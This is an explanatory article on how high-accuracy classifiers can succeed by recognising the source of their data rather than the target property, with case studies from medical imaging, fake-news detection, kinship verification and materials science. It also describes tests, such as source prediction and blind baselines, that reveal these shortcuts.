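# Sanity checks for high-accuracy classifiers: does the model read the target property or the data source?

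## How a classifier can score well by recognising where its data came from

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into categories, such as chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. Developers usually build one with machine learning. They collect examples whose correct category (the label) they already know, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit those labels. They then test the model on labelled examples that the algorithm never used. A high score normally counts as evidence that the model detects the intended property, but the model can score just as well by recognising where the examples came from if those with different labels came from different sources.

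One of the most used public collections for fake-news detection combines 21,417 genuine articles, all from the Reuters news agency, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained simple word-counting models on most of the collection and tested them on the rest, and the best model labelled 99.1% of the test articles correctly. Verma also looked at which words pushed a model towards each answer, and several have no bearing on whether a story is true. "Said" and the names of weekdays, both habits of news-agency writing, counted towards "real", while "featured image" and "getty images" counted towards "fake".

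Verma then applied models trained on this collection to LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models ranked false statements above true ones only slightly more often than chance, and none did better than always giving the more common answer. LIAR's statements average about 18 words, compared with roughly 415 for the news articles, so the change of format may explain some of the drop. Still, a model that had learned to tell true statements from false ones should have kept more of its performance.

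### The basic terms

The target property is what the classifier should detect, such as falsehood in the news example or a disease in a medical one. The source is where an example came from, such as a hospital, a website, a camera, a recording session, an author or an existing dataset. Source-label association is how well an example's source predicts its label. In the fake-news collection, this association is total because no publisher appears under both labels.

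A shortcut is a cue, other than the target property, that predicts the label in the collected data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term, which it applies to decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. One of its examples is a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that radiographers place on the scan. This helped it predict the label because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

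Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. It nearly always failed when it could not see the questioner.

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly. AUC ("area under the curve") applies to classifiers that give each example a score, such as a probability of illness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Verma's best model had an AUC of 0.9995 within its own collection, while the AUCs on LIAR were between 0.54 and 0.57.

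### Why a random split does not reveal the problem

The usual way to make a test set is a random split, in which researchers shuffle all the examples, set aside perhaps a fifth for testing, and train on the rest. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not against one that relies on shortcuts.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute scans of 100 patients. At hospital A, 90 of the patients are ill and 10 are healthy; at hospital B, 10 are ill and 90 are healthy. A test set made up of a random fifth of these patients will contain about 18 ill and 2 healthy patients from A, and about 2 ill and 18 healthy patients from B. The training set will have roughly the same proportions. Any link between hospital and illness that the model learns in training will therefore also hold in the test set, and a rule that exploits it will score about as well on both.

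Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new pictures made the same way, so the test score cannot show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network fell to random guessing because it had relied on position.

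The usual ways of making a test more rigorous do not reveal whether a classifier relies on the source. A larger test set only narrows the error bars around the same misleading score. Verma's five-fold cross-validation, which repeats training and testing on five different divisions of the data, agreed closely with the single split. Verma also retrained with the labels shuffled at random, a common check for faults in the testing procedure, and the AUC fell to about chance (0.497), as it should. But shuffling breaks the labels' link with the source as well as with the truth of the articles, so a model that relies entirely on the source also passes this check.

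A random split still correctly estimates how a model will do on further examples from the same sources in the same proportions. But the result can mislead people who read it as a measure of how well the model detects the target property, or of how it will do at a hospital that was not in the data.

### How much accuracy the source alone can give

Suppose a classifier learns nothing about an example except its source. Its best policy is to give every example the more common label for that source. Write P(s) for the share of examples that come from source s, and P(Y=1 | s) and P(Y=0 | s) for the shares of that source's examples with a positive and a negative label. The best accuracy obtainable from the source alone is then

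best source-only accuracy = Σₛ P(s) × max[ P(Y=1 | s), P(Y=0 | s) ]

For the two hospitals, the accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90. A program can identify the hospital and answer "ill" for A and "healthy" for B. It will be right for 180 of the 200 patients without detecting any sign of the illness.

The classifier's AUC is also 0.90. The 100 ill and 100 healthy patients form 10,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The classifier gives everyone from A the same high score and everyone from B the same low score.

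| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Higher score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | ill patient | 8,100 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | tie | 450 |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | tie | 450 |
| B | A | 10 × 10 = 100 | healthy patient | 0 |

The credit adds up to 9,000 out of 10,000. Most of it comes from pairs with one patient from each hospital, which is why it is useful to split an AUC into within-source and between-source parts. If both hospitals later admit ill and healthy patients in equal numbers, the same program will be right half the time and its AUC will be 0.5.

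The baseline for a classifier is therefore the source-only accuracy. In the example, half the patients are ill, so 90% accuracy is better than the 50% from guessing, but no better than predicting from the hospital's name alone. On real data, the formula overestimates this baseline when there are many small sources, and with one example per source it gives 100%. Finding each source's more common label in the training set and scoring those guesses on the test set avoids this problem.

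Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, trained a neural network to tell mice with mutations from normal controls using skull scans. The scans came from a pool of 5,814 contributed by 23 studies. Most of the controls came from four surveys of natural variation that contained no mutants. On 422 test scans, half of them from mutants, the network was 87.2% accurate. A classifier given only the name of the contributing study reached 87.4%.

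A match like this shows what the source could account for, but it does not prove that the network uses the source. Examining the errors can help determine whether it does. In the hospital example, a program that only identifies the hospital is wrong about exactly 20 people: the ten ill patients at B and the ten healthy ones at A. An imperfect detector of the illness itself would get many of those 20 right and make its mistakes on other patients. The formula also assumes that a model can identify the source from the input. This is a safe assumption for chest X-rays, since *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that identified which of four public collections an image came from almost without error.

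### When every source supplies only one label

If hospital A instead sends only ill patients and hospital B sends only healthy ones, the data are fully confounded, meaning that every source supplies a single label. Each maximum in the formula then equals 1, so a classifier can reach 100% accuracy by recognising the source alone. The data also no longer include the 20 patients who could have been used to test whether the classifier recognises the illness or the hospital.

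The ill patients in the data are the same people as the patients from hospital A, so a perfect illness detector and a perfect hospital detector give the same answer for every patient. Accuracy, AUC, calibration and any other figure calculated from labels and scores will therefore also be the same for both. Imperfect models are no easier to interpret, because a model that gets five patients wrong may have misjudged either whether they were ill or which hospital they came from. A perfect score on such data is also not evidence that the model relies on the source.

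Neither adding more patients from the same two hospitals nor applying a statistical correction would help. Schuler and Schuler note that existing tests for this kind of reliance shuffle labels within a source or resample sources within a label. Shuffling has no effect when all the data from a source has the same label.

Real collections often take each class from a different source. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) warns of this problem in composite collections that take their COVID-19 cases from one dataset and their comparison cases from another. Studies that claimed to recognise criminality from photographs of faces have had the same problem.

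Biologically plausible mistakes can make the ambiguity harder to notice. Schuler and Schuler trained a second network to name which of 16 genes or genetic elements a mutant mouse carried, and each of these labels came from a single study. Six studies supplied one label each, and the network classified every test mouse from those six correctly, as it would whether it recognised the mutation or the study. Of its 20 errors on the other mice, six confused members of one gene family with each other. The network could have made these six errors because related mutations deform the skull in similar ways. But the mice for all three members of that family were bred in a single study to compare them, so a network that recognised the study would have made the same mistakes.

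Determining whether the classifier detects the illness or the hospital requires information that the original data and scores do not contain. A researcher can collect new data, such as scans of healthy patients from hospital A or of patients from a third hospital that treats both groups. They can also erase the hospital's marker from a scan, leave the lungs unchanged, and see whether the score changes. If each label comes from several hospitals, they can retrain the model without some of those hospitals and then test it on them. This last check is limited because the model can still rely on anything that all the ill-only hospitals have in common.

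### Shortcuts, leakage and wrong labels

People discussing benchmarks often confuse shortcuts with two other faults that distort test scores, leakage and wrong labels. Leakage, in the narrow sense, means that information about the test examples reached the model during training. In the simplest case, copies of the same example are in both the training and test sets. A shortcut can exist without either fault. Even if every label is correct and every test example is new, a classifier can still score 90% by using the hospital's name.

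*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) measures label errors, duplicate pages and source marks in a single dataset. RVL-CDIP is a standard test for document classifiers, with 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and résumé, all from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. About 10.5% of the labels are wrong, and 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Litigants stamped most pages with an identification code that records the page's place in the archive and so marks its source. A classifier given only features of these codes reached 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing.

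Correcting the labels and retraining raised accuracy by 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points, while leaving out the duplicated test pages lowered it by 1.8 to 4.2 points. The image-based models that Larson and Leach had trained lost 3.1 to 4.8 points when the codes on the test pages were blanked out. Four image models that had never trained on the collection became slightly more accurate after the same change, so the pages had not simply become harder to read.

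The faults also made each other worse. Larson and Leach found that the codes helped a model most on mislabelled pages, where the content points to one category and the label to another, because the codes helped it reproduce the wrong label. After they corrected the labels and retrained the models, blanking out the codes lowered the image models' scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

Removing duplicate images from a benchmark can leave differences between its data sources in place. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a popular collection of brain scans for tumour detection and found that 28.8% of its test images had a near-identical copy in the training set. When they removed those images and retested nine kinds of neural network, average performance rose by only about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the tumour-free scans came from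 a different source than the scans with tumours, and a simple model given only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, told the two groups apart with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 0.959. The best network, which was given the scans themselves, reached 0.989. The comparison shows how closely source and diagnosis are linked in this collection, but not how the networks reach their answers, because they never receive those file properties.

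Terminology varies between papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, use "leakage" for any spurious link between inputs and labels that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This definition covers both duplicates and many shortcuts, and they count the pneumonia detector that failed at new hospitals as an example. Their survey found leakage in this broad sense in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. The fix depends on the kind of leakage, because deleting duplicates does not stop a data source from giving away the label.

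## Testing whether the source can be recognised from the data

A classifier can exploit the source only if the source can be recognised from its input. The source-prediction test checks this by training a classifier to predict each example's source. It is easy to run because it needs only the existing data and a record of where each example came from.

### How to run the test

1. Replace each example's label with the name of its source.
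2. Take the same number of examples from every source. Otherwise a classifier can score well by always naming the largest one.
3. Split the data by patient or by photographed object, so that all images of one patient are in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier can recognise a patient and recall where they were scanned.
4. Train the same kind of model as for the real task, with the same preprocessing.
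5. Compare the balanced accuracy across the sources with chance, which is 1/k for k sources.

A control run shows whether the procedure inflates the score. The researcher takes the patients from one real source, divides them at random into k pretend sources of equal size, and repeats the test. These groups differ only by chance, so accuracy on the test set should be about 1/k. If it is clearly higher, something is wrong with the split between training and test data. For example, images of the same patient may be in both sets, which lets the model memorise which pretend source each patient belongs to.

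Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, ran a version of this control on 1,880 brain scans from 41 sites. They randomly divided the scans into ten artificial sites of 188 each, and their networks classified scans by artificial site correctly about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. On the real sites, accuracy was 85%.

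The target property can also reveal the source. At the two hospitals in the earlier example, 90% of A's patients were ill and 90% of B's were healthy. A perfect illness detector could therefore identify the right hospital for 180 of the 200 patients by assigning the ill to A and the healthy to B. Souza and colleagues had this problem because their scans came from healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease, in proportions that varied by site. Disease status contributed significantly to the site predictions, as did scanner type.

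Using only healthy patients, or equal numbers of ill and healthy patients from each hospital, avoids this. Neither is possible with fully confounded data. If each label comes from a single hospital, predicting the hospital is the same task as predicting the label, so the test only repeats the original experiment. But if several hospitals supply the ill patients, a researcher can still test whether a model can tell those hospitals apart.

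### Naming the dataset in 2011 and 2024

Torralba and Efros (2011) made this test well known with a game in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, in which players had to tell which of twelve popular photograph collections a picture came from. Most people in their labs got more than 75% right when shown three especially distinctive pictures from each collection. Torralba and Efros then trained a simple classifier on 1,000 random pictures per collection. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

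Some of this was unsurprising, because some collections favoured street scenes and others single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only the cars, cropped from the pictures in five of the collections. The classifier identified the correct collection for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, another had many racing cars, and in a third small objects often blocked part of the car. Models trained to find cars also did worse on collections other than their own. Their average precision, a measure of how well they rank pictures with cars above pictures without, fell from 53.4% to 27.5%.

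Researchers spent much of the next decade building larger and more varied image collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three of these, YFCC, CC and DataComp, each containing millions of pictures from the internet. A modern neural network identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They also tested all 20 possible trios from a set of six collections, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. The lowest accuracy, 62.8%, came from a trio in which two collections drew on the same archive of web pages.

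Liu and He give good evidence that the network did not memorise its training pictures. Using more training data and applying augmentation (randomly cropping, distorting and blending the training pictures) both make memorising harder, and both improved the network's accuracy on new pictures.

| Training pictures per collection | No augmentation | Full augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 72.4% |
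| 100,000 | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 76.8% | 84.7% |

The pretend-source control gave the opposite pattern. Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. With up to 10,000 pictures per set and no augmentation, the network learned to sort its training pictures perfectly but was right only about 33% of the time on new ones. With 100,000 pictures per set, it could not learn to sort even the training pictures.

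It is less clear what the network did recognise. It may have used traces of file compression, so Liu and He degraded all the pictures and retrained it. Accuracy was still 75.1% with heavy random noise and 68.4% with pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, although both changes would disrupt most such traces. The network also seems to have used the content of the pictures. When Liu and He reused its internal features to sort pictures into 1,000 object categories, accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights. A network that had learned only about file formats should not have done so much better than random weights.

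Twenty machine-learning researchers who tried the same three-way task averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the training images without a time limit. They noticed white backgrounds and product shots in DataComp, and people and scenery in YFCC. Looking through the data is therefore a poor substitute for running the test. Liu and He conclude that the exact patterns behind the network's much higher score remain largely unclear.

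### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays might seem harder to tell apart by source, since they all show the same part of the body in shades of grey. Dack and Dai tested the four largest public collections, three American and one Spanish, in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025). They sampled 100,000 frontal images from each, saved them in the same format with the same compression, resized them, and split them by patient. They also cropped each image to the lungs and covered the top corners with black squares, because hospitals often put markers there.

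A standard image network, ResNet50, still identified the collection almost without error. Dack and Dai then removed more and more of the image and retrained. The table gives average F1 scores, for which chance is 25%. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and here it nearly equals the accuracy.

| What the network received | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs | 99.3% | 95.4% |
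| Lung and heart tissue only | 99.0% | 91.6% |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6% | 61.3% |
| Filled-in shapes of the organs | 86.6% | 68.4% |
| Cropped image with its pixels shuffled | 62.5% | not tested |

Shuffling the pixels destroys every shape and texture and leaves only the mix of light and dark, which was enough for a score of 62.5%. Shuffling patches of the image instead keeps the local texture, and the score was 97.8%. Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture drive the result and that anatomy is largely irrelevant. They are probably right about what the network relies on in a full image, but the outlines contain neither brightness nor texture and still gave 88.6%. The organs filled different shares of the frame in different collections. The Spanish images, for instance, had larger lungs and less background.

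These results do not show whether the differences are technical. The collections also differ in their patients and mix of diseases, and Dack and Dai did not match them on either. A program drew the organ outlines, and its mistakes may vary from one collection to another.

Correcting the brightness, a common remedy, may achieve little. Souza and colleagues adjusted every brain scan to match the brightness distribution of a reference scan, and their network's accuracy at naming the site stayed at 85%. They then replaced the scans with maps of how far each brain had to be stretched or squeezed to fit a standard one. These maps contain no brightness information, but accuracy was still 54% across the 41 sites.

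### Mammograms

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) ran the source-prediction test alongside the real task, which was to find suspicious exams in a Canadian breast screening programme. Only 149 of the programme's 5,997 exams were suspicious, and the study tested whether adding abnormal cases from two other collections would help a classifier find them. One collection has scanned films and the other has digital images from China, and neither contains any normal exams.

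The researchers preprocessed all the images in the same way. They rescaled each image's brightness to run from 0 to 1, cropped the image to the breast and set everything else to black, which removed labels and markers. They also flipped right breasts so that every image faced the same way. They then used a network already trained on mammograms to convert each image into a list of numbers (its features), and trained only a simple final layer on top.

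When they trained that layer to name the collection, it correctly classified 99.7%, 98.8% and 100% of the images in the three classes, with a balanced accuracy of 99.5% and an AUC of 0.9998. The difference between normal and abnormal breasts cannot explain this result, because the final layer also separated the two collections that contain only abnormal cases.

Training on the extra cases made the classifier worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones. Trained on the screening programme alone, it had an AUC of 0.737. This fell to 0.644 with the Chinese cases added, 0.640 with the scanned films, and 0.620 with both. All the tests used the same images from the screening programme. At a fixed threshold, the share of abnormal images it caught fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

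Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues argue that the added data pushed the classifier towards recognising the source. Source did help predict the label in training, since every external image was abnormal. But another of their results fits this explanation poorly. When they also added external abnormal cases to the test set, the AUC was only 0.648 to 0.653. The normal test images still came only from the screening programme, so a classifier that relied on the source would have ranked nearly every external case above the normal images. Unless external cases made up a small share of the abnormal ones, the AUC should have risen well above 0.737.

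The decline may have other causes. The external cases were mostly more obvious than those found in screening, so the classifier may have learned the wrong signs from them. Each training batch also had a fixed quota of 20 abnormal images, so including external cases left less room for screening cases.

### Recognising the source and using it

The mammography results show why a high score on the source-prediction test does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut. The test trains a model to predict the source. Training a model to detect illness rewards recognising the source only if the source also predicts the label, and even then the illness may be easier to detect. Researchers distinguish between encoding an attribute, meaning that someone can recover it from a model's features, and using it, meaning that it affects the model's answers.

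A high score does show how much a shortcut could contribute. Suppose a model names the right hospital with probability q in the two-hospital example, and that its mistakes are equally likely for ill and healthy patients. If it answers "ill" whenever it names A, its accuracy at detecting illness is

0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

This is 90% when q = 1, as before, and 70% when q = 0.75, so even a mediocre source classifier could raise the score well above 50%.

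Most research on whether models encode and use information about a patient's group concerns age, sex and race, but the same reasoning applies to hospitals. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examined a network that read chest X-rays. Sex and race were easy to see in its internal features, but its final disease scores showed no obvious pattern by either. This suggests that the network encoded sex and race without using them to predict disease, though a visual check of plots can miss small effects.

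In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tested whether disease classifiers use information about age and sex. Sharma took the features that six models had computed from eye photographs or chest X-rays, removed the directions that correspond to age and sex, and retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained. Its AUC fell in all 12 combinations of model and disease data, by up to 0.09. The classifier may have used age as a stand-in for disease, or the disease may change the eye in some of the same ways that ageing does, so that removing age also removes real signs of disease.

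To test whether the models used age and sex as a shortcut, Sharma paired each ill patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex then no longer predicted the diagnosis. Removing them from the features now lowered AUC by no more than 0.005, the smallest effect the method could reliably detect, which suggests a shortcut. All six models encoded age and sex, so finding them in the features could not have shown whether a model relied on them.

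### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories cut, stain and scan differently. Many AI tools in this field now build on foundation models, large networks that learn from huge numbers of unlabelled tissue images and convert new images into features. Other researchers then train small classifiers on those features. If one foundation model's features encode which hospital an image came from, that information can reach many tools.

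de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small images covering five cancer types and five medical centres. They took 100 images for each available pairing of centre and cancer, which limits how much the cancer type can reveal about the centre. Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, named the centre more accurately than the cancer for every model. With the features from Phikon-v2, it was right about the centre 99.3% of the time and about the cancer 83.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images with the most similar features, was also better at naming the centre for every model except one, Virchow2.

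De Jong and colleagues also looked for signs that the centre affected the answers. When the nearest-neighbour classifier confused breast and colon cancer, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, about one in five would have come from the same centre as the test image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is much better evidence than the 99.3% figure that the classifier uses information about the centre, although it applies most directly to classifiers that compare neighbours.

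*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in every model. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Correcting the features afterwards made such errors less likely but did not eliminate them.

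If every model encodes the hospital, the useful comparison is how strongly the hospital competes with the biology. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measure this for each image with

margin = (d_centre − d_tissue) / (d_centre + d_tissue)

Here d_tissue is the average distance to the five most similar images of the same tissue type from other centres. d_centre is the average distance to the five most similar images of a different tissue type from the same centre. A positive margin means that biology affects how the model arranges its images more than the centre does, and a negative margin means the reverse.

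On a tumour-detection benchmark, the CONCH model had a median margin of 0.20, so the misleading images from the same centre were typically 1.5 times as far away as the correct matches from other centres. For Hibou-L the median was −0.44, and the correct matches were about 2.6 times as far away as the misleading images. Yet both models' features separated tumour from normal tissue with 97% balanced accuracy and identified the centre with at least 95%.

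Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between centre and tissue type. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings). Across the 20 models, those with the highest source-prediction scores almost always had the lowest margins. A score of 95% is therefore of little use for judging one model on its own, but comparing scores between models on the same data can indicate which are more likely to take the shortcut.

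### What a low score shows

A low score is reassuring only for the model, input and preprocessing that produced it. If Liu and He had stopped at 10,000 training pictures per collection without augmentation, they would have reported 43.2% accuracy, not far above chance, for collections that the same network separated with 84.7% accuracy. On Dack and Dai's organ outlines, the vision transformer scored 61.3%, while ResNet50 scored 88.6%.

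A simple classifier can also miss information that a more flexible one finds. After Sharma removed age from the features, no linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features, could recover it, but a small neural network still could. Anyone relying on a low score should therefore try several kinds of model, including one at least as flexible as the classifier in question, and check that accuracy has stopped rising as the training set grows.

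## Predicting the label from data that cannot contain the target

A blind baseline is a classifier trained to predict the real labels from information that cannot contain the target property, such as the edges of a chest X-ray. It measures directly how much recognising the source would help a model predict the label, which the source-prediction test shows only indirectly. If the baseline scores well, a model can score well on that dataset without detecting the target. The test does not require records of where each example came from, so it also works on datasets without them.

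### How to build a blind baseline

Language researchers usually call this a partial-input baseline. The first four steps below follow *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019).

1. Choose information that cannot contain the target. For images this might be the borders, a patch of background, or the file's size and dimensions. For patient records it might be the scanner model, and for pairs of texts, one of the two.
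2. Reduce every training and test example to that information.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.
5. Compare the result with chance and with the headline score, using the same test set and the same measure for all three.

Step 3 trains a new model, so its result describes the dataset. Masking parts of the input to an already trained model instead tests that model.

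Chance in step 5 should mean the accuracy of always giving the most common label. If 90% of the examples are negative, a baseline with 90% accuracy is no better than chance. The choice in step 1 also affects how to read the result. Image borders should not predict disease, so any score clearly above chance points to a problem with how the data was collected. But a patient's age predicts many diseases, so a baseline given only age would beat chance even on perfectly collected data.

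In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone is not enough to determine the answer. Yet when Feng and colleagues trained a model on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, it was right 70.1% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The same kind of model reached 88.3% with both sentences, so about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing was available without the premise. One cause is that the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use particular words when they had to contradict a premise.

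### Relatives cut from the same photograph

Kinship verification means deciding from pictures of two faces whether the people are close relatives. *Neighborhood Repulsed Metric Learning for Kinship Verification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2014) introduced two collections that became common benchmarks, KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II. They contain 533 and 1,000 pairs of parents and children, many of them public figures. To make unrelated pairs, Lu and colleagues matched each parent at random with somebody else's child.

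They disclosed that the two faces in each related pair of KinFaceW-II came from one photograph, while those in KinFaceW-I came from different photographs. They included both kinds because one possible use of the technology is to work out how the people in a single picture are related. They also noticed that scores were higher on KinFaceW-II, and explained that shared lighting and other conditions made the task easier. But the unrelated pairs were random combinations, so a program could also do well on KinFaceW-II by checking whether two faces came from the same photograph.

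In *Comments on the "Kinship Face in the Wild" Data Sets*, Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid (2016) measured the distance between the average colours of the two face images in each pair. This method used no training and no facial features, but its results were comparable to the state of the art. They recommended that researchers stop using both data sets unless they had a compelling reason. Lu and colleagues had converted their images to greyscale, so colour cannot explain their results, but other traces of a shared photograph, such as blur and the direction of the light, could survive that conversion.

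Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, built a stronger baseline from web pictures of groups of people who were unlikely to be related. They found the pictures with search terms such as "business meeting" and "sport team photos", and cut 145,618 faces out of 24,827 photographs. They then trained a neural network to distinguish pairs of faces from the same photograph from pairs taken from two different photographs. Its AUC on new pairs was 0.98. They applied the network to five kinship collections without retraining it, and counted "same photograph" as "related".

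| Collection | Same-photo detector | Median published method | Best published method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 78.8% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 82.8% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 67.2% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | 68.8% | 74.9% | not given |
| TSKinFace (both parents and a child) | 88.6% | 87.2% | 93.4% | 79.5% |

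On KinFaceW-II, only 3 of the 26 published methods that Dawson and colleagues list did better than the detector. On Families in the Wild, by far the largest of the five collections, the detector did much worse than most of the methods, so shared photographs are a much smaller problem there. The detector's figures are probably a little high, because Dawson and colleagues set its decision threshold on part of each kinship collection and chose the face crop that worked best.

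The detector's 76.8% on KinFaceW-I is hard to explain if the related pairs come from different photographs, as the dataset's original description says. Bordallo Lopez and colleagues write that in most of these pairs both faces come from the same photograph, so the description may be wrong for some of them. The detector may also respond to shared ethnic background, which is more likely among relatives, and among members of one sports team, than among people from two random pictures.

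Dawson and colleagues recommend running a same-photo detector when building a kinship collection, and either removing pairs from the same photo or making them equally common among relatives and strangers. But the older benchmarks stayed in use. *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (Robinson, Shao and Fu, 2020) still listed 96.9% and 97.1% as the best results on the two KinFaceW collections.

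### COVID-19 X-rays with the lungs blacked out

Early in the pandemic, many groups built COVID-19 detectors by combining X-rays from one public repository of COVID-19 cases with older collections of chest X-rays. One group reported 98% accuracy using 50 COVID-19 images from the repository and 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, trained AlexNet, an older image network, to identify which of four collections an X-ray came from with most of the lungs hidden. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square of up to 300 by 300 pixels. Because the data were fully confounded, distinguishing the COVID-19 repository from the other three collections was the same task as detecting COVID-19.

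With the largest square, the AUCs for separating the COVID-19 repository from the other collections were 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993, the last for the children's X-rays. When Maguolo and Nanni evened out the contrast, trimmed the images to similar proportions and used a smaller square, the AUCs were still 0.921 to 0.974. For comparison, they cite a group that collected its own images of both kinds instead of merging public data. That group's detector had an AUC of 0.80 with the lungs visible, though its test may have been harder in other ways too, since it included X-rays taken from both the front and the back.

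An AUC can overstate how well a classifier would work in practice. With the largest square, the network correctly identified 88 of the repository's 144 images, but it also assigned 3,434 images from the largest collection to the repository. The AUC was still high because those mistakes were a small share of more than 100,000 images.

Maguolo and Nanni also used the blacked-out images to check a different test design. They trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from two of the other collections and took the non-COVID test images from the third. The AUC was between 0.36 and 0.68. A fair test should give about 0.5, because the images contain almost nothing about the disease. The lowest AUCs came from testing on the children's X-rays, which looked unlike the other non-COVID images and which the network tended to classify as COVID-19. An AUC well below 0.5 is therefore also a sign that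 source differences affect the result.

The black square hid both the lungs and some differences between the collections. Maguolo and Nanni point out that this makes their scores a minimum, and that a network given the whole image might recognise the source even more easily.

### Predicting a material's properties from its authors

Research groups tend to specialise, and materials improve over the years, so the authors and date of a paper can hint at how good the material in it is. Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, tested whether models that predict the properties of materials could be exploiting this. For each of five tasks, Jablonka trained three models on the same data:

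- a direct model that predicts the property from a description of the material's chemistry
- a metadata model that predicts the paper's authors, journal and year from the same description
- a proxy model that predicts the property from the metadata model's guesses alone

| Task | Result for the proxy model |
|---|---|
| Whether a metal-organic framework (a porous crystal) is in the top 10% for heat resistance | accuracy 0.901, against 0.923 for the direct model |
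| Whether such a framework survives the removal of solvent | accuracy 0.655, above the baseline but below the direct model |
| Whether a perovskite solar cell is in the top 10% for efficiency | accuracy 0.900, against 0.899 for the direct model |
| The colour of light from molecules used in displays | error between that of the direct model and that of always guessing the average |
| The capacity of battery materials | no better than always guessing the average |

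The two closest matches are the weakest evidence. Always answering "no" in a top-10% task is right about 90% of the time, and neither solar-cell model did better than that. Jablonka's simple baseline instead used random guesses in proportion to the labels, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and makes 0.90 look good. Jablonka acknowledges that the effect for heat resistance shrinks or disappears under other measures.

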